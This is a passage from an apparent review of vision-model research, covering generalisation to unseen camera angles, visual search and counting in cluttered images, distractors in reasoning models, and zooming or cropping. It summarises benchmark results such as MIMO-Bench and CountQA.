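Ding (2026), in *Beyond the Training Cameras*, tested this with computer-generated scenes of a red and a blue sphere on a chequered floor. The software adjusted the camera's aim and zoom so that the centres of the spheres always fell on the same two pixels, because their positions would otherwise reveal the viewing direction. The viewing direction α is the horizontal angle between the camera's line of sight and the perpendicular to the line joining the spheres. With the centres fixed, α affects only the apparent sizes of the spheres,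 the shading, the shadows and the look of the floor.

The readout is a linear map from the features h of the two spheres in a single image to a pair of numbers:

(u₁, u₂) = Ah + b ≈ (cos α, sin α)

The estimated direction is the angle of the point (u₁, u₂), so outputs of 0.5 and 0.87 give about 60°. Using a cosine and a sine avoids a jump between 359° and 0°. Random guesses would be wrong by 90° on average.

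Ding trained the readouts on cameras that followed six circular paths, then tested them in eight new scenes on cameras that followed four ellipses. Parts of the ellipses lie where no training camera had been. Ding measured the distance from each test camera to the nearest training camera in units of the gap between the spheres. Of the 448 test views, 200 were less than 0.25 units away and count as within coverage, and 203 were at least 0.5 units away and count as outside it.

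For comparison, Ding trained a small neural network on only the measured position and area of each sphere in the image and the measured size, position and spread of its shadow. The table gives the mean error in degrees. The last column is for a version that replaces the spheres with scanned household objects.

| Source of the readout | Spheres, within coverage | Spheres, outside coverage | Scanned objects, outside coverage |
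|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 2.1 | 6.2 | 21.8 |
| PixArt-α | 4.5 | 6.5 | 94.4 |
| DINOv2 | 2.6 | 6.8 | 47.5 |
| SigLIP | 3.0 | 7.5 | 46.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2.1 | 7.7 | 14.4 |
| CLIP | 2.6 | 8.0 | 56.1 |
| DiT-XL/2 | 4.4 | 8.3 | not given |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 6.5 | 22.3 | 107.7 |
| Measured geometry | 2.4 | 63.4 | 42.2 |

Of the eight pretrained networks, four generate images (PixArt-α, DiT-XL/2 and two versions of Stable Diffusion), two learned from images alone (DINOv2 and MAE), and two learned from images with captions (CLIP and SigLIP). Within training coverage, the measured geometry was as good a basis for the readout as any of the networks. Outside it, the error stayed at about 6 to 8 degrees for seven of the eight networks, while the geometric decoder's error rose to 63 degrees.

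In every network, Ding found a plane in feature space, the same for all scenes, in which the difference between the two spheres' features moves round a circle as α changes. This regularity might explain why a linear readout extends to new cameras, but a clear plane is not enough to make the readout extend, since Stable Diffusion 3 had the clearest plane and its readout extended worst.

Some of the networks' advantage may also come from the floor, which the geometric decoder did not receive. When the floor pattern varied between scenes, the error outside coverage rose from 6.8° to 16.7° for DINOv2 and from 6.5° to 39.8° for PixArt-α.

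Replacing the spheres with cylinders raised DINOv2's error outside coverage to 54.6°, although it was only 1.2° within. The visible part of a cylinder's top changes with the height of the camera as well as its direction. Every view outside coverage combined a direction with a camera elevation that the training views near that direction lacked, so the readout had probably learned a cue that then misled it. A mug is more like a cylinder than a sphere. With scanned objects, only Stable Diffusion 1.5 and MAE still extended reasonably well, and DINOv2, SigLIP and CLIP did slightly worse outside coverage than the measured geometry. (The geometric decoder was poor at these objects everywhere, with an error of 49.4° within coverage.)

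The camera positions in this study were new to the readout, but the pretrained networks may have learned from many photographs taken at similar angles. The experiment therefore shows that pretraining can make it unnecessary to collect every view for a new task, but not how a network handles a view that was also missing from its pretraining.

### Searching crowded images

Most web photographs contain more than one object, so pretraining data includes many cluttered scenes. If a lack of such examples were the whole problem, large multimodal models should have overcome it.

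*Human-Like Attention?* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2026) gave the same visual searches to 1,250 people and three small models: Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Gemma 3 27B. They had to say whether an image of 4 to 256 items contained a plain yellow square or, in three-dimensional scenes, a yellow cube. When only the target was yellow, the models erred in less than 5 per cent of cases at every display size. In conjunction searches with three kinds of distractor, their error rate reached 40 to 50 per cent in large displays, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

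Searches that were hard for people were also hard for the models, with a rank correlation of 0.82 between their error rates across 18 combinations of task and scene type. But people and models erred in different ways. People took longer to decide that the target was absent, and were usually right. When the target was an untextured yellow square among 255 textured ones, the models missed about half of the targets that were present but almost never reported one that was absent. The models had to answer immediately, without written reasoning, while people could search for up to 20 seconds.

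*What do MLLMs know about "Waldo"?* (Mundra, Mondal and colleagues, 2026) used larger models and more natural scenes. (MLLMs are multimodal large language models, which include the VLMs in earlier sections.) Their benchmark, MIMO-Bench, has 3,402 multiple-choice questions about the attributes of a single object, such as a blue-handled bottle on the top shelf of the rightmost rack. On average, 47.7 other objects of the same kind surround the target. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

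| Who or what answered | Real photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| People | 89.3 | 85.7 |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning effort | 52.8 | 49.8 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning effort | 32.0 | 28.0 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 47.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low reasoning effort | 46.5 | 71.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, low reasoning effort | 45.5 | 73.0 |
| Always the most common answer | 34.3 | 34.3 |

The Gemini 3 models' high scores on generated images remain unexplained. Gemini 2.5 Pro made those images but scored only 47.2 per cent on them. Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash are the newest models in the clutter tests described here, and models released later in 2026 may do better.

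In further experiments on 800 of the questions, Mundra and colleagues drew a box around the target so that the model no longer had to work out which object the question meant. Accuracy rose by 6.0 to 25.5 points, with an average of 15.5, but no model exceeded about 65 per cent. Finding the right object therefore accounts for much of the difficulty, though not all of it.

They also covered everything outside a window around the target with grey, leaving the target at its original size. Most models became more accurate as the window shrank and fewer similar objects remained visible. Grey also removes useful context and draws attention to the window, so the researchers tried erasing similar objects and filling in the background instead, with much the same result. The gain varied widely between images, and the number of objects removed did not predict it.

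The kinds of error also suggest competition between objects. The models got the target pillow's type wrong 26 per cent of the time and its colour wrong 78 per cent of the time. A model that looks at the wrong pillow may still get the type right, because neighbouring pillows are often the same type, but it will usually get the colour wrong.

### Counting in cluttered photographs

Clutter does not lower accuracy in every test. For *CountQA*, Tamarapalli, Grover and colleagues (2025) photographed everyday scenes, counted the objects on the spot and asked 15 models how many there were. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave the exact number 42.9 per cent of the time. The researchers labelled each photograph as focused or cluttered, and OpenAI's o4-mini and Qwen VL Max did slightly better on the cluttered ones.

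The cluttered photographs had fewer objects to count, 11.5 on average compared with 15.7, and the number of objects strongly affects accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 60.3 per cent of the time with one to five objects and 13.9 per cent with more than fifty. Tamarapalli and colleagues think the lower counts outweighed the harm from clutter. That is plausible, but they did not compare photographs with equal counts, so the test cannot show how much harm clutter did. It does show that a scene can be hard for reasons other than a busy background.

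### Reasoning for longer

GPT-5's score on real photographs rose by about 21 points when it reasoned at medium instead of minimal effort. Other models gained less or nothing from extra reasoning. On a subset of MIMO-Bench, more effort raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's attribute score from 53.3 to 56.9 per cent but left Gemini 3.1 Pro's at about 53.

Bae, Ok and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models*, examined how distractors affect the reasoning itself. They used an image editor to insert one to four objects into photographs with a single clear subject. For instance, a birdcage could appear in a photograph of a bird or of a vehicle. They tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, including Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. For each question they sampled five answers and ranked them by length to compare longer and shorter reasoning about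 the same image.

Irrelevant sentences in the question made the models reason for longer and get more answers wrong, as earlier work had found for text-only models. Distracting objects in the image lowered accuracy at every reasoning length but did not make the models reason for longer. In these photographs, objects that suggested a different answer, like a birdcage beside a vehicle, lowered accuracy most, while objects that fitted the subject lowered it little or not at all.

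The content of the models' reasoning mattered more than its length. When less than 20 per cent of the visual details in Qwen3-VL's reasoning concerned distractors, it was right more than 97 per cent of the time. When the share exceeded 50 per cent, it was almost always wrong. To test whether these details caused the errors, Bae and colleagues blocked the final answer from drawing on the words about distractors, and accuracy rose. Blocking the words about the target lowered accuracy. This is stronger evidence than the correlation on Distract-Bench. Telling the models to reason only from the main object's features helped a little, by 0.5 to 1.2 points on the edited photographs and 1.8 to 4.0 on Waterbirds.

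### Zooming and cropping

Some models can choose a region of an image, crop it and enlarge it. As with the close-ups of tangled curves, this can reveal details that the camera recorded but the model could not make out, and it leaves fewer distractors. Zooming can therefore help where more reasoning about the first view cannot.

Mundra and colleagues tested a simple form of cropping. The model first gave the coordinates of a region that should be sufficient to answer the question. Software then cropped the image to that region, and the model answered from the crop. All seven models improved, by an average of about 6 points. The gains ranged from 0.9 points for Qwen3-VL 8B to 16.9 for InternVL3 14B.

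In a related test, the researchers supplied crops 768 pixels wide, centred on the true target, and the same seven models gained 9.5 points on average. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different numbers of questions, but it suggests that the models often chose poor regions. Qwen3-VL 8B gained 8.6 points from a crop around the true target and hardly anything from its own crop. A zoom tool therefore still depends on finding the target in the crowded image, as other selectors do. Even with the researchers' crops, the 13 models in that test averaged 48 per cent, compared with 76 per cent on standard benchmarks.

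Models can also inspect an image in steps without enlarging it. In *Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning*, Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025) drew three horizontal lines across each image and told the model to scan it band by band. They scored visual search by the harmonic mean of accuracy with and without a target, so a model that always answers "absent" scores zero. On flat images with 20 to 50 objects, the average score rose from 0.48 to 0.73 for GPT-4o and from 0.34 to 0.66 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Instructions without the lines were not enough. The lines add no information about the objects, so the models must already have had the evidence and failed to use it. The benefit was smaller for counting objects in real photographs, where GPT-4o improved from 29.8 to 35.7 per cent and Qwen2.5-VL got slightly worse.

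### What more data has done for each problem

Large-scale pretraining now covers many conditions that were once unfamiliar to networks, and networks also handle some that were probably still absent from their training data. Where a gap remains, further training on relevant examples often closes most of it, as it did for the LAION-C distortions.

More examples also help with clutter, but less completely. Burden, Prunty and colleagues (2025), in *I Spy With My Model's Eye*, asked GPT-4o which quarter of an image contained a 2 among 5s of the same colour, or a 5 among 2s. Its accuracy fell as the number of distractors rose. Further training on 100 or 1,000 examples with up to 49 distractors improved accuracy substantially, and the gain carried over to images with 50 to 99. Part of the harm was therefore excess risk that general pretraining had not removed. But the search remained harder than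 finding a digit of a different colour, for which GPT-4o's accuracy did not depend on the number of distractors. On LAION-C, Stickers remained the hardest distortion after further training, with an error of 33 per cent, though some of the patches may have hidden the evidence.

None of these clutter studies varied the amount of pretraining data, so they cannot show how much it has already helped or whether more would. Comparisons between models of different sizes are a poor substitute. On MIMO-Bench's real photographs, InternVL3 scored 34.4 per cent with 8 billion parameters, 42.3 with 38 billion and 40.2 with 78 billion. The 38-billion version also had a much larger image encoder than the 8-billion version, and the 78-billion version used that same encoder with a larger language model. To study coverage, researchers have removed similar images from the training data and invented new distortions,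 but in these experiments they did not remove a range of camera angles from pretraining and then test the network on those angles.
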